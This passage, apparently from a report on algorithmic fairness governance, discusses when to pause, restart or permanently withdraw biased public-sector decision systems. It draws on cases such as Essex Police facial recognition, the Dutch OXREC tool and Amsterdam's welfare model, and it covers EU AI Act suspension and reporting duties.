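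Automatic triggers miss other problems because they respond only to what someone has decided to measure. A monitor that compares approval rates would not detect that two formulas had been swapped if the errors balanced out between groups. Triggers can also fire too often. In the patient-record simulations by Roy and colleagues, pausing at every alarm would have caused 27 needless pauses at the middle limit. Staff who have been through several needless pauses will probably ask for a higher limit.

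It is best to let either a preset trigger or a human overseer start a pause. When the trigger fires, the system stops unless a named manager decides within, say, two working days to keep it running and records why. If the harm would be irreversible, the system should stop without this delay. An overseer can also order a pause when no trigger has fired. Setting the rule in advance removes some of the reasons for hesitating that Gaube and colleagues list, because nobody has to justify the disruption of a pause when the trigger fires.

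### Essex Police: two studies of one system

Essex Police began using live facial recognition in August 2024. Its cameras alert officers if a passer-by's face resembles one on a watchlist of people who are wanted, missing or at risk. The force's own account, *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), credits the cameras with over 120 arrests. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the cameras scanned 2.5 million people.

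Critics complained in May 2025 that Essex Police's equality assessment for live facial recognition relied on tests of other software, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. The force replied that it had commissioned studies of its own system from the University of Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). It last used the cameras on 26 August 2025. The Cambridge report arrived first, and the force paused deployments while it examined the results and waited for NPL's report, which came three months later. The public learned of the pause from an audit by the data protection regulator, who said the force had to reduce the risks before using the cameras again.

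The counts from the Cambridge study in the table come from Briefly's *UK cops suspend live facial recog as study finds racial bias*.

| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 2,251 observations, 536 of them of Black participants | The same footage as in NPL's 2022 tests for two other forces |
| Settings | Several match thresholds | Several match thresholds, and watchlists of 1,800, 18,000 and 180,000 |
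| Correct identifications | Significantly more likely for Black participants than for others, and more likely for men than women | Most likely for Black men and least likely for white men, but not significantly |
| False alerts | 6, of which 4 involved Black people | No significant bias at thresholds of 55, 60 and 65 |

These results conflict less than they seem to. In both studies, the software was best at identifying Black men. The studies differ on whether chance could explain the gap, which depends partly on the sample size. Identification rates of 60 and 50 per cent, for example, would be about 4 standard deviations apart with the Cambridge study's 536 and 1,715 observations, but only 1.4 apart with 100 observations in each group. (If the same participants walked past the Cambridge cameras several times, the observations are not independent and the evidence is weaker than their number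 suggests.)

Essex Police gives neither NPL's sample size nor the size of the gap in either study, so readers can't tell whether NPL's result contradicts the Cambridge finding or is just less precise. The two studies also measure slightly different things. By reusing old footage, NPL can compare different software on identical images, but it learns less about how the system performs with Essex's own cameras.

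There were too few false alerts to support a firm conclusion. If they had been spread randomly among participants, at least four of the six would have involved Black people about 3 per cent of the time. At least three would have done so 15 per cent of the time, so a single alert makes a large difference. The Cambridge researchers called the finding suggestive but not conclusive, which is fair but hard to reconcile with the force's statement that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identifications.

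Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, wrote that the cameras were more likely to "target" Black people. The significant finding was narrower and concerned people on the watchlist, whom the cameras were supposed to find. Although a wanted person can hardly complain about being correctly recognised, the police are enforcing the law unequally if the cameras find wanted Black people more reliably than wanted white people. Matt Bland, a criminologist involved in the Cambridge study, said that this "warrants further investigation".

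The force examined its own records and found no disparity after alerts, interventions or arrests. Those records can't be used to test the Cambridge finding, because they don't include wanted people whom the cameras missed. The force also doesn't record the demographic make-up of its watchlists, except in special analyses.

The pause was easy to justify because one study had found a significant gap, a second was on its way, and the police could still look for wanted people in other ways. The case for restarting is weaker. In May 2026 the force said that a threshold of 55 would be equitable. That claim relies on NPL finding no significant bias at 55, which is reassuring only if the test could have detected a gap that matters. The Police Chief Scientific Adviser had advised against going higher than 55, because the cameras would miss more offenders, and thought that lowering the threshold to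 51 was not necessarily worth the extra false alarms. The supplier says it has reduced the disparity, but the force reports no independent test of the improved software. If the force installs a new version, NPL's results for the old one may no longer apply.

When the two studies came out, the force told Computer Weekly that it was confident it could start using the cameras again. The force did not give a restart date in its account from May.

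### OXREC: seven years of wrong scores

The Dutch probation service used OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, about 43,500 times a year to estimate how likely suspects and offenders were to reoffend. The result appeared in reports to prosecutors and judges, alongside the probation officer's own assessment. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate, found three faults that had been in the software since the service introduced it in 2018:

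- The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped. This made prisoners' risk look too low and non-prisoners' risk too high.
- The software treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners. Because of the swap, they ended up with the correct formula anyway.
- The weight for drug problems in the general reoffending score was 0.512 instead of 0.571, so the software underestimated the risk for people who had them.

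The inspectorate simulated every possible combination of answers to the tool's questions. For general reoffending, these faults and others in how the service applied the tool put 14.4 per cent of simulated cases in too low a risk category and 6.7 per cent in too high a one. For violent reoffending, the figures were 4.2 and 1.7 per cent. Some combinations are more common than others among real clients, so the true shares may differ. If the true shares were similar, about 9,000 people a year were put in the wrong category for general reoffending.

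The inspectorate also criticised the tool because its weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009. Seena Fazel, who led the Dutch validation study, told NL Times (2026) that it was wrong to say the tool relied on old Swedish data, because his team had adapted it to the Dutch population. Both descriptions are partly right, because the adaptation lowered everyone's estimated risk in the same way but kept the Swedish weights. The tool gave a randomly chosen reoffender a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 75 per cent of the time in Sweden, but only 68 per cent of the time in the Netherlands. Guessing would achieve 50 per cent.

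Two of the inputs, neighbourhood and income, were likely stand-ins for race or nationality. The legal scholar Gijs van Dijck had warned about the neighbourhood score in 2020, but the service took no steps to measure or reduce possible discrimination. It replied that the tool didn't use ethnicity as an input, and that the neighbourhood score changed the results by only 0 to 2 per cent on average. If that is true, leaving the score out would have reduced accuracy very little, so the score is hard to defend as necessary.

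Probation officers were free to disagree with OXREC, but their final judgement matched its category in 78 per cent of cases. This doesn't prove that they deferred to it, since two sound assessments would often match too. But the set-up encouraged them to defer. They saw OXREC's result immediately before giving their own judgement, but not which answers had raised the score. In a training podcast, they heard that their judgement alone was as reliable as tossing a coin. Some of the five officers interviewed by the inspectorate said that OXREC could sway them when they were in doubt. The faults went unnoticed for years despite tens of thousands of human reviews annually.

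The inspectorate warned the service's boards in July 2025. It thought it logical to fix the software as soon as possible, or to suspend its use if the fix would take long, but it had not studied how suspending it would affect the service's work. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OXREC on 12 February 2026. The justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), explains that a responsible pause took time to prepare. At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 more times between the warning and the pause. A fallback prepared in advance could have prevented many of those uses.

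During the pause, officers still assess risk with the structured questionnaire, but a check such as a second reader replaces OXREC. The letter includes no estimate of this method's accuracy. If the podcast's claim about the coin was right, the fallback may be worse than a repaired OXREC. If the claim was wrong, the service had no good reason to teach its staff to distrust their own judgement.

Nobody knows how many people the errors harmed. An official quoted by DutchNews.nl (2026) could not rule out that some had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. The inspectorate could trace the faults back to 2018 because the service had kept the program code and its version history. But according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, it is impossible to reconstruct what officers would have advised without the wrong scores. If officers had had to record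 their own judgement in the software before seeing the score, the service would at least know how often they changed their minds afterwards.

OxRec had not returned to use by June 2026, according to AI Justice Atlas' *The Netherlands* (2026). The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, lists the tool as "in development", with its validation being repeated. The ministry expected to update parliament in autumn 2026.

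### Conditions for a restart

The investigation should identify the cause before the system restarts, even if the alarm has stopped, because the mix of applicants may have changed and could change back. The proposed cause should also explain the pattern of the alarms. For example, if the university blames a wrong entry in its ranking table, correcting that entry in the preserved version should remove Alexa's alarm and leave unrelated scores unchanged. If nobody can find the cause, the operator can still restart a part of the system that it can show works. Otherwise, it should keep the system paused until the pause's final date.

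Next, someone has to test the correction, because even a sensible repair can go wrong. In OXREC, two of the faults cancelled out for people who had spent less than six months in prison, so fixing only the swapped formulas would have given them the wrong formula for the first time. Scoring the preserved files with both the old and corrected versions would reveal a side effect like this.

Testing a correction on old files is not enough, though, because developers may have used those files to choose it. Suppose they try 20 corrections and none works, so the true gap stays at 10 points. Even if they measure each correction on a new sample of 200 people per group, the best result will typically show a gap of only about 1 point, by luck. The chosen version therefore needs a final test on cases that were not used to choose it.

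While a system is paused, the operator can run the corrected version in the background on the cases that staff are deciding, without showing anyone the results. This provides fresh data and allows a comparison with the fallback. Before restarting the system, the operator should have to establish that the gap is small, which takes more data than failing to find a significant one. Suppose approval rates are near 50 per cent, the corrected system has a true gap of 2 points, and the operator's limit is 10. With about 300 people per group, a 95 per cent interval would typically run from −6 to 10 points, only just within the limit. A limit of 5 points would require about 2,100 people per group. An operator with few applicants may have to restart with less certainty, in which case it could begin with a small share of cases and have staff read every refusal.

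Before restarting the system, the operator should also write down what would lead them to pause it again. The old alarm limit is probably too high, because a system that has already failed once deserves less trust. If the operator originally put the chance that the system was unfair at one in five, and now puts it at one in three, the formula for alarm limits gives a limit half as high. As after any update, the sceptic starts again with a stake of 1.

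The last condition is approval by someone other than the person who wants the system back. The person who wants it back has usually promised savings or struggled with the backlog, and can easily read an unclear test result as a success. In the Dutch case, both the probation service and the ministry have said that they want OXREC back once the improvements are in place, so the inspectorate would be a better judge of whether the improvements have been made. Essex Police consulted its ethics committee and the Police Chief Scientific Adviser but made the decision itself. This is a weaker safeguard than requiring outside approval, because the force can overrule its advisers.

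Independent approvers have their own bias towards keeping a system paused, because people tend to blame them for a bad restart and rarely for a long queue. They should therefore see the fallback's error rate and waiting times as well as the test results, and should have to give written reasons by the review date whether they approve or refuse the restart.

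## Withdrawing a system for good

Some systems never meet the conditions for a restart. An operator can justify withdrawing a system for good if the unfairness follows from its purpose or from the only data available, if corrections have failed, if the benefit is too small to justify the remaining harm, or if the use is unlawful. An alarm alone doesn't establish any of these, so the operator needs to investigate before withdrawing the system.

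### Grounds for withdrawal

In 2020 the UK's governments cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator estimated A-level grades, which decide university places, mainly from each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their pupils. If nobody at a school had recently got the top grade, even an outstanding pupil there was unlikely to get it. Better software could hardly have solved this, because nobody had sat the exams and the data contained little else that would identify such a pupil. After protests, the exam boards switched to grades based on teachers' assessments, as Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, describe. (Teachers graded more generously than exams had, so the fallback had a fault too.)

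The hospital score that predicted medical costs was different because the patients' records contained a better target, so the company could correct it. Before withdrawing a system because of its data, an operator should check whether another target or other data would remove the fault. But it shouldn't demand proof that the system can never discriminate, a standard that the staff who would take over couldn't meet either. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* that it is almost impossible to prevent discrimination in algorithms completely.

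Even slight unfairness can justify withdrawing a system that has little benefit. In 2020, users noticed that Twitter's photo-cropping software seemed to favour white faces, and the company's own tests later found slight preferences for white people and for women. Twitter largely stopped using the software instead of trying to remove these preferences, because it saved users very little effort and they could crop their own pictures.

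Whether unlawful use is a ground for withdrawing a system for good depends on what the law forbids. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a system that combined Dutch agencies' records to flag people for possible benefit fraud. The court held that the legislation behind SyRI breached the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. It did not find that SyRI discriminated. In Arkansas, a court struck down an algorithm that had cut disabled people's hours of home care, because the state had not followed the proper procedure for introducing it. A state can fix that kind of fault by following the procedure and adopting the same algorithm again, even if the algorithm is unfair.

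It is harder to say when corrections have failed, because the next one might work. Suppose the operator initially thinks there is a probability $q$ that the fault is fixable, and that each attempt has a probability $s$ of success if it is. After $n$ failed attempts, the probability that the fault is fixable is

$$q_n = \frac{q(1-s)^n}{q(1-s)^n + 1 - q}$$

With $q$ at 80 per cent and $s$ at 50 per cent, the first attempt has a 40 per cent chance of working. The chance falls to 33 per cent after one failure and 17 per cent after three. A single failure is therefore fairly weak evidence that the next attempt will fail too. The operator also has to weigh the benefits of a successful attempt against the downsides of trying again, including harm to the people on whom it tests the new version.

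### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam withdrew Smart Check, a system for choosing which welfare applications its investigators should examine, after one failed correction. The city began designing it in 2019. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a higher share of errors, and it expected to save €2.4 million a year.

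The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It gave each applicant a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as their assets and whether they had received benefits before, but not their gender, nationality or age. In March 2022, a council representing welfare recipients asked the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead. In its entry in the Dutch algorithm register on Overheid.nl, it promised to determine after a pilot whether the new method was better for residents.

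The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged files without consequences for the applicants. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports later analysed the city's data, and the table shows figures for the original model from its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
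|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants worse on the last, because a larger share of the flags against them were wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Applicants with a non-Western nationality fared worst on this measure, with a rate almost twice that of applicants with a Western nationality.

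To correct this, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to the others among those who had needed investigation, and did the reverse among those who had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared on past cases. But the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants widened on the last measure in the table. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other applicants, and their disadvantage grew.

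From June to August 2023, the corrected model screened all new applications. It was biased in the opposite direction from the original, wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. (Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the 22 per cent, so chance may explain part of the difference.) The model also led to more investigations, not fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. In late November the city announced that it was shelving the project.

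Part of the failure looked fixable. The model's threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, because more than half of the past cases used in training had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations, but it might not have corrected the reversal of the bias, which Lighthouse Reports found harder to explain.

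Withdrawing the model was still reasonable, because it had shown almost no benefit to justify another trial on real applicants. The city could have learned much of this at less risk by running the model in the background, which would also have let it compare the model with its caseworkers on the same applications.

However, withdrawing the system did not give applicants a fair process. The city had also tested its caseworkers and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than people of other nationalities. It therefore now has as much reason to monitor its caseworkers as it had to monitor the model.

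### Why systems end

Amsterdam's own tests exposed the fault, which seems to be unusual. Researchers at the Data Justice Lab looked for government systems that agencies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, report 61 cases, which they found mainly in 2020 by asking experts and searching news reports, official documents and websites. They studied 12 of these in depth and interviewed 23 people. They then counted the factors behind each ending:

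| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| Agency's doubts about effectiveness | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
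| Other | 5 | 8% |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 | 5% |

Most systems had several factors against them, 2.4 on average, so the shares add up to far more than 100 per cent. Doubts about effectiveness came up more than twice as often as government concerns about fairness and privacy combined. An agency may find it easier to admit that a system doesn't work than that it discriminates, so the stated reasons may understate the role of unfairness.

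The total also includes different kinds of cases. Eighteen of the 61 were bans or moratoriums imposed in advance, mostly on facial recognition, and some of the police forces they covered may never have used it. Agencies stopped another 31 systems after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development.

Johnson and colleagues studied how systems come to be abandoned. They chose 40 systems that critics wanted stopped, 24 of which operators had abandoned, and built a timeline for each from public sources. They describe six phases: discovery, when somebody learns that a system exists or does harm; diagnosis, when critics gather evidence about it; dissemination, when they publicise their concerns; dialogue, when they confront the organisation responsible; decision, when somebody chooses whether to repair, keep or abandon the system; and death, when people deal with the consequences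 of an abandoned system. The phases can repeat, overlap or be missing.

Operators chose to end most of the abandoned systems themselves, but often under outside pressure. For example, Oregon's human services department used a tool for four years to screen reports of child maltreatment, then dropped it within weeks of an Associated Press story. When courts or regulators forced a system to end, the process took much longer, often several years. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on expert advice before reaching a settlement.

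Neither study counts how often an operator's own monitoring started the process, but the figures from Redden and colleagues give a rough upper limit. Of the 31 systems stopped after agencies had started using them, 18 ended because of a government review or legal challenge, so at most 13 could have ended purely on the agency's initiative. Critical media coverage played a part in 17 of the 31, which may include some of those 13.

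Even this ceiling applies only to endings that became public. If an agency's monitor finds a fault and the agency quietly switches the system off, researchers are unlikely to hear of it. Johnson and colleagues also selected their cases because critics had called for an end, so their sample was bound to make outside pressure look important. Both samples lean towards the United States or North America. Researchers can't use either to estimate what share of unfair systems ever ends, because nobody knows how many unfair systems there are.

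A Swedish audit avoids some of these problems because it did not start from known failures. Sweden's national audit office (Riksrevisionen, 2026) examined how seven large agencies guard against ethnic discrimination in decisions made by staff or software. The agencies relied mainly on complaints and seldom looked for risks on their own initiative. Their routine quality checks did not compare results between ethnic groups. A few had at some point compared results for people born in Sweden and people born abroad, but only the police had used such an analysis to look for discrimination.

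Complaints are a weak substitute for monitoring. In 2024 Swedish customs carried out almost 100,000 physical checks and received 12 complaints of discrimination by ethnicity or age. Discrimination might be rare, but someone stopped at the border can't see whom the officers let through, and so may not know they have grounds to complain.

### A Swedish model that ended during an inspection

One of the seven agencies, the Swedish Social Insurance Agency, had used a machine-learning model since 2013. The model scored parents who claimed compensation for staying home with a sick child, and the agency investigated those with the highest scores. In 2018 an official inspectorate concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment. The agency rejected the finding and kept using the model.

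The agency also refused to give journalists its data, but the inspectorate still had a set from 2017 and released it. It covered 6,129 investigated parents, 1,047 of them chosen at random and the rest by the model. The random sample made it possible to compare the model's choices with how often each group really made mistakes. In November 2024 the results appeared in Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*:

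| | Compared with | Chance of selection | Chance of wrongful selection if they had made no mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times |
| People with a foreign background | People with a Swedish background | almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| People without a degree | People with a degree | over 3.3 times | over 3 times |
| People on below-median incomes | People on above-median incomes | almost 3 times | over 3 times |

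The evidence is clearest for women. They made no more mistakes than men in the random sample, and the model's flags were correct slightly less often for them. People with a foreign background who had filled in the form correctly were far more likely to be investigated than others who had done so. An agency that cares only about the accuracy of its flags could still call the model fair to people with a foreign background, because its flags were correct 1.2 times as often for them as for others.

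After the inspectorate's report, the agency designed its own fairness test, which was too lenient to catch this. A group failed the first step only if its share of the people selected was double or half its share of the random sample, or differed from it by more than 30 percentage points. If women made up half of the random sample, they could make up 79 per cent of those selected and still pass this step. A group that passed needed no further check.

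Amnesty International (2024) called for the agency to stop using the system immediately. In February 2025 a minister said in reply to a parliamentary question that he assumed the agency was applying the law correctly (Riksdagen, 2025). On 19 June the data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection. In its letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025), IMY cited the journalists' article, asked how the agency used personal data to select people, and warned that breaches could lead to a reprimand, an order or a fine.

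The agency answered on 5 September that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. On 18 November the authority closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) explains that the case was closed because the processing the authority meant to examine had ended.

The agency said in Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model* that it had suspended the model to check its compliance with the EU's AI Act. It did not concede any unfairness. It said it had no plans to resume using it because employers now sent the agency data on absences, which it expected to be fairly accurate. The second reason is a good one, because the agency gains little from guessing who might be lying if it can check directly whether a parent was at work.

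Closing the case saved the authority work and rewarded the agency for stopping early. If stopping made no difference to how hard regulators pursued a case, operators would have less reason to stop before a ruling. But the people the model had selected over 12 years got no finding they could use in a claim, and other agencies with similar models learned nothing about what the law allows. Operators could also conclude that they can run a disputed system until an inspector arrives and then avoid a ruling by switching it off.

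The missing ruling would have been useful to the agency. Försäkringskassan's March 2026 report to the government, *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete*, describes other risk profiles. One, already in use, looks for people who received sick pay from the state and wages from an employer for the same period. Another, in a pilot, combines a risk model with network analysis to find deliberate fraud. The first seems less open to the old objection because it looks for a contradiction in a person's own records. The second may raise many of the questions that the inspection left unanswered.

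A regulator could keep most of the advantages of an early stop by dropping the fine but finishing a short inquiry. The inquiry would need to establish at least what data the model used, whom it affected and whether the same use would be lawful in future.

### Rite Aid: a ban after use had stopped

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) pursued a company that had already stopped using facial recognition. Johnson and colleagues note that in December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using the technology because of the risks to consumers. The FTC alleged that between 2012 and 2020 the chain's cameras had compared shoppers with pictures of suspected shoplifters, and that false matches had led staff to follow, search or accuse innocent people. It also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas.

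Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to the order in a settlement, so no court tested the evidence. The company said it had stopped using the technology more than three years earlier, so the order didn't end any current use. Unlike a voluntary stop, however, the order barred Rite Aid from restarting for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms built from them, and to tell others who held them to do the same.

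### Taking the system out of service

Switching off the software is often easier than dealing with everything that relied on it. Johnson and colleagues found that stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to abandon than systems that other processes depended on. When a court struck down the Arkansas algorithm, officials had to scramble to develop another way of allocating care. An operator should list everything that uses the score before setting an end date. For example, if the university's scholarship software also uses the admissions score, it might treat a missing score as zero and reject everyone.

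Old scores may also remain in case files, on watchlists or in spreadsheets that staff have copied, and other organisations may have received them. The operator should remove them from every record used to make decisions, and tell the recipients to do the same. It should also address models trained on the old decisions. If the university trains a new model on past admissions decisions that the old score influenced, the new model can learn to reject applicants like Alexa.

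People may bring claims years after a system is withdrawn, and they can't prove much if the operator has deleted the model and its scores. The operator should therefore move the copy it preserved for the investigation to storage that only people handling claims, audits and inquiries can access, then delete the working copies. It should keep the stored copy until the time limits for claims have passed, as far as data protection law and any deletion order allow. The records should include a random sample like the one that made the Swedish analysis possible, ideally held by a separate body.

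Contracts can make withdrawal harder. A deployer that stops using a system may still owe fees for the rest of the term, and the provider may hold the only copy of the model. The contract should let the deployer end it early if the system proves unfair, and require the provider to hand over the records, delete the deployer's data and help with later claims. It should also set out who pays for the harm. In Arkansas, the state had to pay the whole settlement to the people who had sued, with nothing from the algorithm's developer.

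A product can stay on the market after one customer stops using it. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a system for predicting where crime will occur, its maker changed its name to Geolitica. The company still had contracts with other cities. In 2023 another police technology company, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property, and SoundThinking still maintains versions of the software.

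A ban on a named product is easy to evade by switching supplier or brand. The Rite Aid order instead applies to a type of technology, whoever supplies it and whatever it is called. An operator can write its own withdrawal decision the same way, by naming the purpose, the target and the data it will not use again.

It can also test any proposed replacement on the stored files. Suppose the old system flagged 100 of 1,000 people, 40 of them wrongly, and the new one also flags 100. A large overlap between the two groups is weak evidence of a shared fault, because two good systems would both flag the 60 people who were rightly flagged. But if the new system also flags 30 of the 40 people who were wrongly flagged, it probably has the same fault.

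## Who must act and report to the authorities

The law sometimes determines whether an operator must correct, restrict, pause or withdraw a system, and it may also require the operator to tell a public authority. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind and is the fullest attempt so far to divide the work between providers and deployers. The rules cover "high-risk" systems, which according to the European Commission's *AI Act* include software that sorts CVs, scores borrowers or determines who gets into education. Most of the rules don't apply until December 2027.

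### The deployer's duty to suspend

The European Commission's *Article 26*, an online copy of the Act's rules for deployers, requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that using the system according to its instructions may result in the system presenting a risk. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, without undue delay.

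Under the wording "reason to consider" and "may", little evidence is required. Alexa's case would probably be enough once Unica has entered the same university in other files and seen the scores drop, but a gap between two applicants would not be. The university doesn't have to know the cause first or establish that the treatment is unlawful.

The duty to suspend covers only use that follows the provider's instructions. If the provider warns against rejecting people automatically and the university does so anyway, the duty does not apply to the resulting unfairness. The university must still end the practice, because another paragraph of the same article of the Act requires deployers to follow the instructions. If the instructions let each customer set its own threshold, a customer that sets an unfair one is still following them, so the duty to suspend applies.

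A bank that follows the financial rules on internal governance counts as having met the Act's duty to monitor the system. This provision refers only to monitoring, so a bank that finds a risk still seems required to report it and suspend the system.

The Act doesn't specify who should make the decisions during the suspension, or when the deployer may start using the system again. A benefits agency could comply with Article 26(5) and still leave thousands of claimants waiting, which is one reason to prepare the fallback beforehand.

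### How much risk is too much

A duty to suspend a system that "may" present a risk could, if read literally, stop almost any system, since all of them make mistakes. Whether the duty allows a proportionate response depends on what "risk" means, and the Act's definition comes from elsewhere.

Article 26(5) refers to Article 79(1). The European Commission's *Article 79* uses the definition of a "product presenting a risk" from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), a law on product checks that covers goods such as toys and machinery. Under that definition, a product presents a risk if it could harm a protected interest more than is "considered reasonable and acceptable" for its intended purpose, or under normal or foreseeable conditions of use. Article 79 limits the definition to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

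A deployer doesn't have to suspend a system over every risk, but it can't keep an unfair system running on the ground that the problem isn't urgent. This is because Article 79(1) doesn't use the product law's separate category of "serious risk", which covers dangers that require authorities to intervene rapidly.

The definition was written for products like toasters, which can be safe enough even if they occasionally burn someone. An acceptable degree of unfairness is harder to define. Unlawful discrimination can hardly be acceptable, but a gap that the deployer can justify is not unlawful. In practice, the deployer has to apply the proportionality test described earlier before it knows whether it must suspend the system.

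Suppose a benefits agency's software can't be corrected or restricted, and the staff who would replace it make more mistakes about every group. The agency could argue that the remaining gap between groups is acceptable given the system's purpose. That argument would fail if the software used race or sex directly.

Once the risk is too great, the deployer has much less discretion. It "shall suspend the use of that system", and the text mentions no milder measures. It is debatable whether a restriction could be enough. The employer whose interview software misheard applicants when the sound was poor could argue that it has suspended the risky use by sending poor recordings to staff, and that duties under EU law are generally read proportionately. The product law also directs authorities to make sure that businesses take "appropriate and proportionate" corrective action. Against this, Article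 79 lets authorities "prohibit or restrict" a system, so the legislators knew how to provide for a partial measure and didn't do so for deployers.

The literal reading is safer for a deployer, and following it needn't be very disruptive, because the Act sets no minimum length for a suspension. The employer could stop all the ratings on Monday, check the clear recordings, and resume rating those on Wednesday if they are fine. It would then have suspended the system, as the text requires, and ended up with the restriction it wanted. The choice of reading matters more for a system that can't stop for even two days.

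Breaking the rules for deployers can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. (For small and medium-sized companies it is whichever is lower, and each member state decides how far to fine its public bodies.)

### What providers must do, and what authorities can order

A provider has more choice than a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to consider its system in breach of the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must immediately investigate the causes with the deployer that reported the problem, and inform the authorities.

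"Withdrawal" has a narrower meaning here than in the previous section, where it meant ending use for good. In the Act's definitions, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, reproduces online, withdrawing a system means preventing one that is still in the supply chain from reaching customers. Recalling a system means getting it back from deployers, taking it out of service or disabling it. Suppose 20 universities use the admissions software. If the provider withdraws it, no other university can get it, but those 20 can keep using it to score applicants. To stop them, the provider has to recall it. An organisation that receives notice that a product has been "withdrawn" shouldn't assume its own copy has been switched off.

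It makes some sense to give providers and deployers different duties, because usually only the provider can repair the model. If the provider tells all 20 universities that the software marks down applicants from certain institutions, each university has reason to consider that the software presents a risk, and may have to suspend it. A fault found at one university can therefore lead all 20 to stop using the software, even if the provider chose only to prepare a correction. This protects applicants whose universities have no monitor, but it also gives the provider a reason to describe the fault as narrowly as it honestly can.

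A market surveillance authority must also act if it has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk. It must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If the system doesn't comply, the authority requires the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it within a period the authority sets, of at most 15 working days. If the operator doesn't do enough, the authority bans or restricts the system in its country. It then notifies the other member states and the Commission, and if none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified under the Act.

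These orders depend on a breach of the Act, but a system can treat people unfairly even when its provider has documented and tested it as required. For high-risk systems, Article 82 lets the authority demand measures against a remaining risk even if the system complies with the Act.

Market surveillance authorities often come from product safety and may know little about discrimination, so the Act requires them to cooperate with bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as national equality bodies. Since July 2026, under an amendment by the European Parliament and Council, an equality body that needs the Act's documentation on a system asks the market surveillance authority for it. The authority must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which reproduces the reasons for the amendment, adds that equality bodies keep any existing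 powers to question operators directly.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Act imposes separate duties for "serious incidents". Most of the definition concerns deaths, injuries, damage to property or the environment, and breakdowns of critical infrastructure. But an incident or malfunction also counts if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights, which includes discrimination law.

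The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a "widespread infringement". The provider can send an incomplete report first if it needs more time.

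A widespread infringement is, roughly, a breach that harms people's collective interests in several countries. It can meet either of two tests. The first requires harm in at least two member states besides the one where the breach originated or the responsible company is based. A German provider whose software rejects women in France and Spain could meet it. The second covers the same kind of breach by one operator in at least three member states at once.

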